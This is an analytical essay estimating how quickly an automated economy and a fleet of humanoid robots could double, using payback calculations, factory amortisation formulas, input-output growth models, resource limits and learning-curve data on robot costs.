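The fall in wages that reduces a robot's earnings should also reduce its cost, because labour is part of that cost. Suppose labour accounts for $60,000 of a $100,000 robot, including the labour that goes into its parts and materials. If labour falls to 40% of its former cost and nothing else changes, the robot costs $64,000. If it does $96,000 of work a year, it pays for itself in eight months instead of twelve and a half.

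If labour cost nothing and other prices stayed the same, the robot would cost $40,000 and the payback time would be back to five months. But other prices would probably change, because machine time becomes more expensive when labour is plentiful and machines are scarce. In the Cobb-Douglas model, machine time costs about four times as much when there is ten times the labour. For a product that uses labour and machines in the average proportions, this exactly cancels the saving on wages, so the robot still costs $100,000. A robot would become cheaper relative to other goods only if it took more labour than average to make.

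It is hard to tell from today's prices which of these effects would be larger. Another way to estimate where prices might settle requires the growth rate as an input. Investors would presumably keep moving money into robots until robots earned no higher return than other machines. In an economy that doubles every year and reinvests everything, each machine has to earn enough each year to cover growth of 0.693 times its price plus its own wear. For a robot that lasts three years, that is 0.693 + 0.333, or about 1.03 times its price each year.

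A $30,000 robot would then net about $30,800 a year, or $3.50 an hour if it ran nonstop. Binder values the same robot's work at $30 an hour, because that is what employers pay people now. At $3.50 an hour, the payback time is nearly 12 months instead of six weeks, which is consistent with an economy that doubles in a year. But predicting the $3.50 would require already knowing how fast the economy was growing.

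Binder avoids the problem by measuring growth in physical output instead of value. He uses US industry accounts, which are in dollars but detailed enough to track tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity fairly closely. A dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed amount of steel, whatever steel costs later. He doesn't convert the result into GDP because he expects full automation to drastically change the prices needed for the conversion. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he also warns against reading too much into each industry's dollar share of his fastest-growing economy, because relative prices would shift as that economy developed.

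### Counting hours instead of dollars

The hours of work needed to make a robot are a physical measure that doesn't depend on prices. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 80 million to 240 million hours, or 8 to 24 hours per robot.

They base their range on other kinds of factory. They calculate from floor space that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and that each plant would take about 2,000 people to build. Running a battery factory takes about as many people as building it, while running a car factory takes two to three times as many as building it.

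If a robot could do this factory work at a person's speed for 6,000 hours a year, it would finish the 24 hours needed for one new robot in about a day and a half. In a year, it could do the factory work for 250 robots, or for 100 at 40% of a person's speed.

Plans for a real humanoid factory suggest more hours of work per robot. Agility's RoboFab is meant to have 500 staff and make 10,000 robots a year, or 100 hours per robot. Denain and Rivière suspect that its true capacity is closer to 60% of the target, which would raise the figure to 167 hours. They note that a larger factory should need fewer people per robot. Even 167 hours of work would take a robot only about ten days, far less than the five months in Forethought's payback calculation.

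These hours cover only the work at the final plant. They leave out the work of making the motors, gears, sensors and batteries, producing the steel and copper, and building the machine tools that shape the parts. Nobody seems to have published the total hours for a humanoid, but its cost allows a rough estimate. If 60% of the cost ultimately pays for labour at $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot takes 600 hours of work to make and a $100,000 robot takes 2,000. The 8 to 24 hours at the plant would then be at most 4% of the total.

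At 6,000 hours a year, one robot could do 600 hours of work in five weeks and 2,000 hours in four months. Robots might not have to do all of the work. Shulman told Patel that most of the wage bill in carmaking ultimately pays for people's knowledge and education rather than for lifting and moving things. AI running on computers could do much of the knowledge work.

So labour probably wouldn't limit the growth of a fleet of capable robots. They could do the work of building their own replacements and many more robots, but they would still need presses, furnaces, machine tools and parts. For example, Denain and Rivière estimate that at today's output of precision gears, factories could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even with unlimited staff to assemble them.

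Binder's model of the whole economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports the same conclusion, because output doubles only slightly faster when labour is completely free.

### What the payback shows about incentives

A dollar payback still indicates how strongly investors would want to build robots at the start. A five-month payback is a return of 240% a year before running costs, and a six-week payback is nearly 900%. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that many people would rather spend than save when real interest rates are 2%, but that if returns were 100%, many more would save, and savers would soon have far more to invest. Binder also expects a surge of investment, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Higher prices would then bring idle and underused factories back into full production.

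The payback time also shows how much robot prices could rise before robots stopped being worth buying. Over three years, Forethought's robot would do $720,000 of work, so its price could rise about sevenfold from $100,000 before it failed to earn back its cost. Binder's would do nearly $790,000 of work, about 26 times its $30,000 price. Shulman similarly argued that chips cost so little compared with the wages they could replace that buyers could afford production methods that would otherwise be very wasteful.

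How long investors have an incentive to buy more robots depends on the same fall in the value of labour. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts three years, and investors keep buying until the return after wear drops to 5% a year. They would stop when a robot's yearly work was worth about $38,000. In the Cobb-Douglas model with no new machines, the world would by then have almost 100 times as much labour as today. With an elasticity of one half, it would have only about five times as much, and investors would have to buy more machines before further robots were worth buying.

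## Adding the factories and the time to build them

A robot fleet that doubles every year needs twice as many factories, presses, furnaces and machine tools each year. The price of a robot includes only a small part of their cost. Shulman explained to Patel that a company might use a factory for ten years and some of its equipment for five, so its accounts charge only a fraction of the cost to each year's production. If the whole industrial system has to double in one year, its owners have to pay the full cost of a second factory out of that year's production.

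### Paying for factories as the fleet grows

Amortisation means spreading the cost of a factory over its years of use. Suppose 1,000 of Forethought's robots are at work, each costing $100,000 and doing $240,000 of work a year. Suppose also that the plants that make the robots and their parts cost $200 million, produce 1,000 robots a year and last ten years. Each robot's price then includes $20,000 for the plants and $80,000 for everything else.

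To double the number of robots in one year, the owners need another 1,000 robots, which cost $80 million excluding the plants, and a second set of plants, which costs $200 million. The total is $280 million, but the robots earn only $240 million a year. The owners can afford to double in about 13 months, because the robots earn more money in the extra month and slightly smaller plants are enough for the slower pace.

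The same balance gives a general formula. Let D be the doubling time, P the payback time, and k the share of a robot's price that pays for factories and equipment. If companies normally spread that cost over ten years, then

D = P[(1 − k) + k(10/D)].

Doubling in one year makes the factory share cost ten times as much, which is Shulman's figure, and doubling in two years makes it cost five times as much. Because D is on both sides, finding it means solving a quadratic equation:

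D = ½[P(1 − k) + √(P²(1 − k)² + 40Pk)].

This ignores wear, construction delays and the gain from reinvesting continuously. A fuller version uses the fleet's growth rate g, the robots' lifetime T, and the average delay L between paying for a factory and using it:

1/P = (g + 1/T)[(1 − k) + k(1 + 10g)e^(gL)].

For every robot at work, the owners build g + 1/T new ones a year, g for growth and 1/T as replacements. Growth multiplies the factory share of the cost by 1 + 10g. Without growth, owners only replace old factories, and the factory share costs what it does today. If the fleet doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the factory share costs about eight times as much, a little less than Shulman's ten.

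The table shows the results of both formulas for a robot with a five-month payback. The last column assumes that robots last three years and that a factory opens, on average, six months after the money for it is spent.

| Share of the robot's price that pays for factories | Doubling time, simple formula | With wear and construction delays |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 0.86 years | 0.90 years |
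| 20% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 40% | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 100% | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

With a factory share of only 10%, the doubling time is already twice the payback time. The simple formula works well for shares up to about 20%, because the things it leaves out nearly cancel each other out.

Forethought makes the correction without a formula. It argues that a robot produces six times as much value in two years as in five months, while the amortised costs are only five times higher, so a two-year doubling is affordable. Two years is 4.8 times five months, so the value falls slightly short of the costs, and the exact break-even is 2.04 years. Multiplying the robot's whole cost by five also assumes that factories account for its entire price, as in the last row of the table. Forethought's range of one to two years corresponds to factory shares from 16% to 95%. A share near 95%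 is hard to believe, since most of a robot's price ultimately pays for labour.

Including the factories adds less to the doubling time if their equipment is shorter-lived. If the 20% share paid for equipment that companies replace every five years, the simple formula would give 10 months instead of 13.

Forethought also expects building faster to cost more. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar think doubling the robot population in five months would require building one in weeks, perhaps 50 times as fast. That requirement seems too strict, because owners can double a fleet in less time than a factory takes to build if they start larger factories well in advance.

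### How much of the cost is factories

The other method in Forethought's note helps show which row of the table is realistic. It estimates how long a factory takes to add as much value as it is worth. Value added is what a factory's products sell for, minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle reproduce itself in a year, and one that adds half as much would need two years.

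US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would take 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1, years to add as much value as their capital is worth. These figures are given in trillions rather than the note's billions because trillions fit the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion.

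These figures imply that manufacturers need about $2.10 of plant for every dollar of value they add in a year. If manufacturers added all $100,000 of a robot's value, making one robot a year would take about $210,000 of plant. Spread over ten years, that comes to $21,000 per robot, or about a fifth of the price. The five-month payback then becomes a doubling time of 1.1 or 1.2 years. Plant's true share of the price is probably somewhat higher, because part of the price goes to electricity, and power stations need much more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

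Forethought adjusts the two-year figure in both directions:

- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar consider this a small correction, because ambitious projects have taken less.
- Human labour makes up very roughly half of the cost of producing physical capital, and the calculation ignores it. Robots would also cost something, though probably less.
- Autonomous factories could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to outweigh the cost of labour.
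- Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

Binder's numbers support the third point. In his model, running factories around the clock raises the growth rate by about 40%, while having to pay for robots and computers, rather than getting labour free, lowers it by only 7% or 8%. But a 40% gain shortens the doubling time only from 2.1 years to 1.5. Reaching a year or less by this method depends on the gain from AI management, the adjustment with the least evidence.

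### What cheaper labour saves

Both authors weigh savings against the cost of new factories. Shulman told Patel that larger scale, better designs and AI labour could cut production costs by a factor of ten or more, which would offset a tenfold rise in capital costs and keep the doubling time under a year.

His conclusion requires much less than a tenfold saving, because only the factory share of the price goes up tenfold. His first estimate implied a payback time of 1.5 to 3 months. From that, the simple formula gives a doubling time, before any savings, of about seven to ten months if the factory share is 20%, and nine to 13 months if it is 40%. His result depends more on his $50,000 robot producing several times as much per year as a worker. If robots and factories both became ten times cheaper, the ten-month doubling time would fall to about three months.

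Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought suppose that human thinking, such as design, planning and supervision, makes up half the cost of building a robot. They say abundant AI would remove that cost and so halve the doubling time, from between one and two years to about a year or less.

But halving the cost shortens the doubling time by less than half. As the fleet grows faster, its owners have to buy new factories sooner, which uses up part of the saving. If the cost of the $100,000 robot with a 20% factory share falls to $50,000 but the factories cost as much as before, the doubling time falls only from 1.1 years to just under one. If the factories also cost half as much, it falls to about nine months. In the extreme case where factories account for the whole price, halving all costs shortens the doubling time from 2.0 years to 1.4.

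Forethought's estimate of about a year still holds, because its overestimates of the factory correction and the saving offset each other. But the estimate depends on a guess about how much of the cost is human thinking, and on robots and AI being able to do all the work in the supply chain.

### Counting every industry

A factory that makes robot parts can't reproduce itself alone. It needs steel, and the steelworks needs ore, electricity and its own machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* traces these connections through the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The paper uses 2017 data for 398 industries, and adds each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. It also includes about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private industry depends on them.

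Suppose a single industry produces $100 of goods a year using equipment worth $70. It uses $50 of the goods as materials and $6 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $44 for new equipment. The equipment can therefore grow at a rate of 44/70, or 0.63, a year and double in 1.1 years.

With many industries, the same balance has to hold for every good at once. In matrix form,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

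where x is a list of how much each industry produces. In this equation D is a matrix, not the doubling time. Ax is what industries use up as materials, Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is what goes into new equipment when everything grows at rate g. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the fastest rate at which the economy can reproduce itself if nobody consumes any of the output. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The solution also gives the mix of industries needed to reach that rate.

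The table shows Binder's annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. The last column shows the results if the robot body cost $300,000 instead of $30,000 and replacing workers took ten times as much computing.

| How much factories run | Free labour | $30,000 robots | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Today's hours | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
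| Full production within today's shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock, as in a war | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

The wartime row still allows for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but couldn't eliminate it.

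The result isn't specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. The average growth rate, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures he considers unreliable, is 0.54 a year, the same as for the United States on that data. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39 a year, which means doubling in 1.8 years.

### Why the price of a robot matters so little

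A robot that costs ten times as much takes ten times as long to pay for itself, but in Binder's model with wartime hours, making both robots and computing ten times more expensive lowers the growth rate by only about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46. Making both free raises it only to 0.85.

Robots are a minor expense in a fast-growing economy. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, they take up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Machinery's share would have to rise 16-fold from 1.1% of the US economy today, and the share of primary metals would rise 11-fold.

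Once the factories and the time to build them are included, the price difference between Forethought's $100,000 robot and Binder's $30,000 one matters much less. Interpolating between Binder's figures, and assuming computing also costs 3.3 times as much, gives a doubling time at wartime hours of about 1.05 years for the $100,000 robot, compared with 0.88 years for the $30,000 one.

When robots are new, their price still determines whether anyone buys them, how much work each must do to pay for itself before it wears out, and how many an owner can afford while existing factories have spare capacity. Once the fleet is so large that each doubling requires new mines, steelworks and power stations, building those becomes the main expense.

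### Delays, mining costs and consumption

Binder's first results assume that every new building and machine starts work as soon as its parts are ready. Delays are expensive in a fast-growing economy because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing something else. To account for this, he multiplies each good's cost by e^(gL), where g is the economy's growth rate and L is the average wait. If the economy grows at 0.66 a year and a building's materials wait six months, the building in effect costs 39% more.

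Construction accounts for about half of the capital the economy needs. At wartime hours, waiting six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year, and the economy doubles in just over a year. If the wait for buildings is two years, growth falls to 0.48 and doubling takes 1.4 years. The average wait is about half the construction time, so a two-year wait means factories take four years to build. Binder thinks robot crews could finish most buildings in three to six months, but his results don't depend on construction being that fast.

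The next table adds the complications one at a time and gives the doubling time in years. The mining row doubles the equipment needed to extract minerals and fuels, partly to allow for a costlier renewable power grid. The delay row assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

| Added to the model | Today's hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
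| $30,000 robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. In the last row, people reinvest only a little over half of what they could, which nearly doubles the doubling time. We can't estimate from industry accounts how much people would choose to consume. The first three rows describe what the machines could do. With delays included, the doubling time is roughly nine months to a year and a half, depending on how many hours factories run.

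### Starting from today's industries

These figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US economy produces a lot of healthcare, housing and retail services and relatively little machinery, so that mix would have to change first. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the fastest way to make that change while keeping people's consumption at its present level.

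Binder uses energy production to measure progress, because everything else needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply. With wartime working hours and no construction delays, energy output first doubles in 2.4 years, then in 1.4, then in 1.1. Realistic delays lengthen the first doubling to about four years. Without delays, machinery and primary metals double within months because they start small.

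The number of robots can grow much faster than energy output in this period. In the version without delays, the fleet grows from almost nothing to 20 million robots in about four years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. It then settles into doubling about once a year. Binder concludes that making robots isn't a significant constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials.

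Forethought expects the first doublings to be quicker than its estimate suggests, because people could help and existing factories could switch to making robots. Binder finds that scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, even if owners could recover an unrealistically high share of their value. Most of these assets are still in use, and many are houses, which can't be used to make steel. The two claims are compatible. Robots are a small part of the economy, so converted factories could make a lot of them, but those factories couldn't replace the power stations and steelworks that a much larger fleet would need.

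### Whether raw materials and energy would run short

A commenter on Forethought's note objected that robot factories can't build more factories "out of thin air". Once labour is cheap, the commenter argued, the land, energy, ore and other inputs that labour needs become scarce and expensive, and they would limit growth long before robots could double at the estimated rate. Mines are especially slow to open. By the commenter's figures, exploration and feasibility studies take more than a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction 2.6 years.

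Davidson replied that the estimate already includes the cost of resources. He explained that it measures how long the world's stock of machines would take to reproduce itself if it were used only to mine materials and build more machines. He agreed that materials would become more expensive, but expected new sources and substitutes to make up for it, as they have in the past. He also denied that a three-year construction time means a three-year doubling time. If robots doubled every year, their owners could open eight times as many mines every three years, though they would have to use more robots for mining.

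Davidson is right about construction times, for the same reason that factories can double in less time than they take to build. He is only partly right about costs. The price of a robot includes today's price of copper and electricity, but Forethought's calculation from factory capital uses figures for manufacturing alone. Those figures exclude mines and power stations, which belong to other industries, and value added leaves out the materials that manufacturers buy from them. So Forethought didn't do the calculation Davidson described. We also can't use today's prices, which reflect today's rate of mining, to estimate what ore would cost if demand doubled every year.

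The past is also a weak guide to whether resource shortages would limit the growth of a robot population. Forethought argues that such shortages have never capped GDP growth, but another reader replied that a shortage of good land kept people close to subsistence for most of history. Modern industry has escaped such limits, but it had decades to find new deposits and invent substitutes.

Binder's model is a better test because it includes the mines and lets their costs rise. Binder estimates that rising metal costs would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Copper is the most important of the metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much copper as people have mined so far, around 800 million tonnes. The average ore mined has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to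 0.5%, and the next doubling would push the poorest ore in use to about 0.37%. Each tonne of copper would then need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today, and more than three times as much in an economy ten times as large. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Energy is a larger problem. People have used about half of the oil recoverable with current methods, and roughly 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building a second copy of the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. An economy that doubled every year would therefore have to stop relying on oil within two or three years. With wartime hours, Binder calculates a doubling time of 0.88 years for fossil fuels at today's costs, 1.4 years if nuclear power replaced the whole fossil-fuelled grid, and 1.5 years if solar panels and batteries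 did. The nuclear and solar figures use projected equipment costs for 2030. With 2023 costs, the solar version would take 1.9 years.

The solar figures assume only four hours of battery storage. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the same article, objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and noted that batteries can be expensive, so the solar economy might double more slowly than he calculated.

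The energy needed to make solar panels also limits growth. A reader of Forethought's note pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels can collect the energy to make new panels. Today's panels take most of a year to do this, so an economy powered entirely by them couldn't double every five months, however cheap its robots were. Another reader replied that no physical law requires it to take so long, since some plants double in a day or two. That is a good argument about distant technology, but the first doublings would have to use panels someone knows how to make.

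Most of these limits would not affect the first doublings of the fleet, because they need so little energy. Ten million robots drawing one kilowatt each would use ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. A billion would need a hundred times as much. The limits therefore matter most for a fleet in the billions, where higher energy prices would probably lengthen the doubling time from one year to about a year and a half, or longer if storing solar power is expensive.

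A shortage of some specialised product could slow growth sooner. One reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main obstacle, because chip-making is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder answered that chip-making needs only a small part of the economy's capital, and that producers could make up for long delays by expanding the industry earlier. The reader was not convinced that more money could speed up such a complex industry, and thought the shortage might appear by the fourth doubling even if it did not appear by the first.

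Binder admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping the affected industry into a larger one. His model assumes that an industry with twice as much equipment can produce twice as much. It can show that chip factories are affordable, but not that anyone could build and staff enough of them in time. The same is true of the precision gears in a robot's joints. A shortage of a part that accounts for 1% of the cost can still stop production if the part has no substitute.

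## Falling robot costs and whether doublings speed up

If robots get cheaper to make as their number grows, each doubling of the fleet can take less time than the one before. Forethought expects this and thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Whether that is plausible depends on how fast the cost of making robots has fallen and on whether everything else a growing fleet needs would get cheaper too.

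### Learning curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. This pattern is called a learning curve. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard*, a guide to estimating the cost of fusion plants, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), writes it as

Y = aX^b,

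where Y is the cost of one unit, X is the total number made so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^b, known as the learning rate. If b is −0.32, the learning rate is 20%, and a robot that costs $100,000 after factories have made 10,000 of them would cost $80,000 after 20,000 and $64,000 after 40,000.

Space launch costs have fallen along a curve about this steep. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the total payload launched, or about 21% each time that total doubled.

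Under an alternative to Wright's rule, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much factories make. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both rules on 62 technologies. Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, but the alternative did almost as well. In nearly every case production had grown exponentially, and the two rules give the same forecasts under exponential growth.

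Wright's rule and its rival imply very different cost declines in a robot boom. Suppose production has been doubling every two years and costs have been falling by about 11% a year. If production then starts doubling every six months, costs will fall by 36% a year under Wright's rule but keep falling by 11% under the rival. Doublings speed up much more under Wright's rule, but the historical record gives only weak grounds for preferring it.

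### Industrial arms

Korus (2017), an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, claims in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* that industrial robots have a very high learning rate of roughly 50%, meaning that their cost halves with each doubling of total production. He shows charts without the numbers behind them, and Forethought warns that ARK doesn't provide its raw data. The accounting firm EY quotes two points from ARK's price series, $47,000 for an average robot in 2011 and about $23,000 in 2022, a fall of about 6% a year.

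Korus also reports that robot makers' gross margins stayed fairly stable over a decade in which prices halved, so their costs must have fallen about as fast as their prices. This is decent evidence that robots became cheaper to make, although the average price would also fall if buyers moved to smaller arms. A comparison in *ARK Disrupt Issue 169*, also from ARK Invest, is much weaker. It derives a fall of 20% a year by comparing Baxter, a commercial robot that sold for $25,000 in 2012, with a two-armed robot that Berkeley researchers thought they could produce for $5,000. These are different machines, and the first figure is a selling price while the second is a hoped-for production cost.

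In 2017 Korus forecast that industrial robots would cost less than $11,000 by 2025, and that makers would sell 3.4 million of them that year. The consultancy Deloitte reports that annual sales have instead been flat at roughly 500,000 since 2021. The price forecast also seems to have been too low, since Deloitte's figures imply about $21,000 per robot in both 2024 and 2030. Deloitte projects revenue of $21 billion from a million robots in 2030, almost double the revenue in 2024, when about half a million were sold. Boston Consulting Group had expected a price of about $24,000 by 2025 because it thought material costs would stop prices from falling further, a forecast that Korus called far too conservative.

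The miss doesn't disprove the 50% learning rate, since a smaller rise in production should bring a smaller fall in cost. But it shows that using a learning curve to predict the price on a particular date also requires predicting sales.

### Humanoids

Goldman Sachs estimated that humanoids became 40% cheaper to make in a year, while its analysts had expected a fall of 15–20%. They credited cheaper components, a wider choice of suppliers, and better designs and manufacturing methods. In the same round of forecasts, Goldman Sachs (2024) started to count simpler robots as well as advanced ones, but that can't explain the drop, because the estimated cost of the most advanced models also fell by 40%, from $250,000 to $150,000.

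We can't work out a learning rate from a single year's fall in costs unless we also know how much total production grew. A 40% fall means a learning rate of 40% if total production doubled once, but only 16% if it grew eightfold, which is three doublings.

The accounts Unitree published for its stock market listing allow a better calculation. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (Zhang, 2026) gives the company's humanoid revenue for each year, and *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026) gives its gross margins. Gasgoo reports that Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives a three-year total of 5,632, which leaves 5,217 for 2025.

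| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Cost to make one (yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 | 87.7% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,000 | 69.3% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 166,000 | 63.2% | 61,000 |

The average price fell by 427,000 yuan over the two years, and about 415,000 of that came out of Unitree's profit on each robot. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) says the company cut prices to speed up sales and win market share. A company can cut prices this way only until its margin runs out. Robotics & Automation News (2026) warns that a price war could strain start-ups and force many to merge.

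Production cost rose in 2024 and then fell by 24% in 2025. Total sales grew from 415 to 5,632 that year, or 3.8 doublings, so the cost fell by about 7% per doubling. Even part of that fall came from the shift to smaller machines, which continued in 2025 with the R1. The cheapest R1 lists for 29,900 yuan, about a third of the G1's starting price, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

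But 7% is a poor guide to mass production, because the company had barely begun to make humanoids. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cautions that learning curves apply only after a product is commercially established, and that its cost may rise before then.

Unitree's four-legged robots are further along, with more than 33,000 sold in three years. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* reports that their average price fell 15.8% to 27,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Over the full year their gross margin rose from 51.7% to 56.7%, so the cost of making one must have fallen by roughly a quarter, which is faster than the price fell. For these robots at least, most of the saving seems to have come from cheaper production and parts.

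Forecasts for the whole industry depend heavily on which robots they include. The research firm IDTechEx expects the average cost of a humanoid to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, according to Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*. Unitree's average was already about $38,000 in 2024, at mid-2026 exchange rates. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects the cost of a humanoid to fall from about $200,000 to $50,000 in the long run. If that fall accompanies growth from 100,000 robots to the billion that the bank expects by mid-century, the learning rate is only about 10%.

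Costs could also rise as robots improve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that Ford's later cars performed better than its earlier ones and cost more. A humanoid with hands good enough for factory work might cost more than those Unitree sells now.

### Todd's fall from $100,000 to $10,000

Todd assumes that humanoids cost $100,000 each when factories make 10,000 a year, and that the cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, as it did for solar power. A thousandfold rise in production is about ten doublings, which would reduce the cost to $10,700 (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). He rounds this to $10,000, about what a car costs to make. He uses yearly production instead of the cumulative production used in learning curves, but both grow at the same rate under steady exponential growth.

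The answer depends heavily on the learning rate. Todd found estimates from 5% to 40% for other industries. After ten doublings, a robot that started at $100,000 would cost $60,000 at a 5% learning rate, $48,000 at the 7% rate from Unitree's humanoids, and $600 at a 40% rate.

He thinks a further tenfold fall, to $1,000, is plausible because a humanoid needs only about a tenth of a car's materials. His allowance for fine-movement parts raises the figure to $2,000. On his 20% curve, the second tenfold fall would take another ten doublings, which means making ten billion robots a year.

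Materials also get cheaper more slowly than the work of turning them into products. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), a plan for a particle accelerator, gives a typical learning rate of 4–7% for raw materials, and Wright found about 5%, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). If raw materials account for $20,000 of a $100,000 robot and get 5% cheaper with each doubling, while everything else gets 20% cheaper, the robot costs about $20,600 after ten doublings. That is nearly twice Todd's figure, and more than half of it is materials.

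### Doublings that get shorter

Forethought expects the growth rate to double when robots become twice as easy to make, so it asks how many times production must double to halve the cost. The table gives its figures for robots and for four groups of industries, with the equivalent learning rates. The robot figure is ARK's, and the others come from Nagy and colleagues' data.

| Sector | Doublings of production to halve the cost | Learning rate |
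|---|---:|---:|
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives three more figures: three doublings for the economy as a whole, two to ten for farming, and 0.2 for computer chips. These count doublings of research effort rather than production, so applying them to robots assumes that spending on robot research doubles whenever the fleet does. Forethought considers this roughly reasonable, since a larger fleet would supply more data and more chances to experiment. It treats the chip figure as an outlier.

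Forethought concludes that the robot fleet will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Todd's 20% learning rate implies 3.1 doublings, near the middle of that range.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling also doubles the growth rate, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, and the total time approaches two years. If it takes three doublings to double the growth rate, each one lasts 79% as long as the one before, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.794), or about 4.8 years.

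| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Endless series |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 79% | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 87% | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| Never | 100% | 10 years | No limit |

The last column shows the longest the assumptions could hold. It is not a forecast, because endless doublings would mean an infinite number of robots. Limits on energy or materials, or the lower limit on costs, would make the assumptions fail sooner.

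The totals are also proportional to the time the first doubling takes, so if it took two years instead of one, every figure in the last two columns would double. The learning rate of a future robot industry is a guess. Even for solar power, which has decades of data, Nagy and colleagues forecast a cost of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030 with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### Extrapolating to Earth's energy limit

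Forethought uses the same reasoning to estimate how short doublings might be by the time robots used as much energy as Earth could spare. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. If 5% of that powered humanoids as efficient as the human body, at 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, or more than 12,000 for every person alive. When Forethought wrote, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so production would have to grow a billionfold, which takes about thirty doublings.

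If doublings become ten times shorter each time production grows by five orders of magnitude, a one-year doubling time falls to a few days by the time robots reach the limit. With three orders instead of five, it falls to a few hours. With one, it falls to less than a second, which is far too short for machines that have to mine and melt ore.

The energy figures make little difference. If each robot drew a kilowatt, ten times as much as Forethought assumes, about three fewer doublings would be possible, and the middle estimate would rise from around nine hours to about nineteen. The learning rate and the rule for how costs fall matter far more. If costs fell by a fixed 11% a year regardless of production, the thirty doublings would take about 13 years, compared with just under five on the three-doubling curve, and the last of them would still take almost three months.

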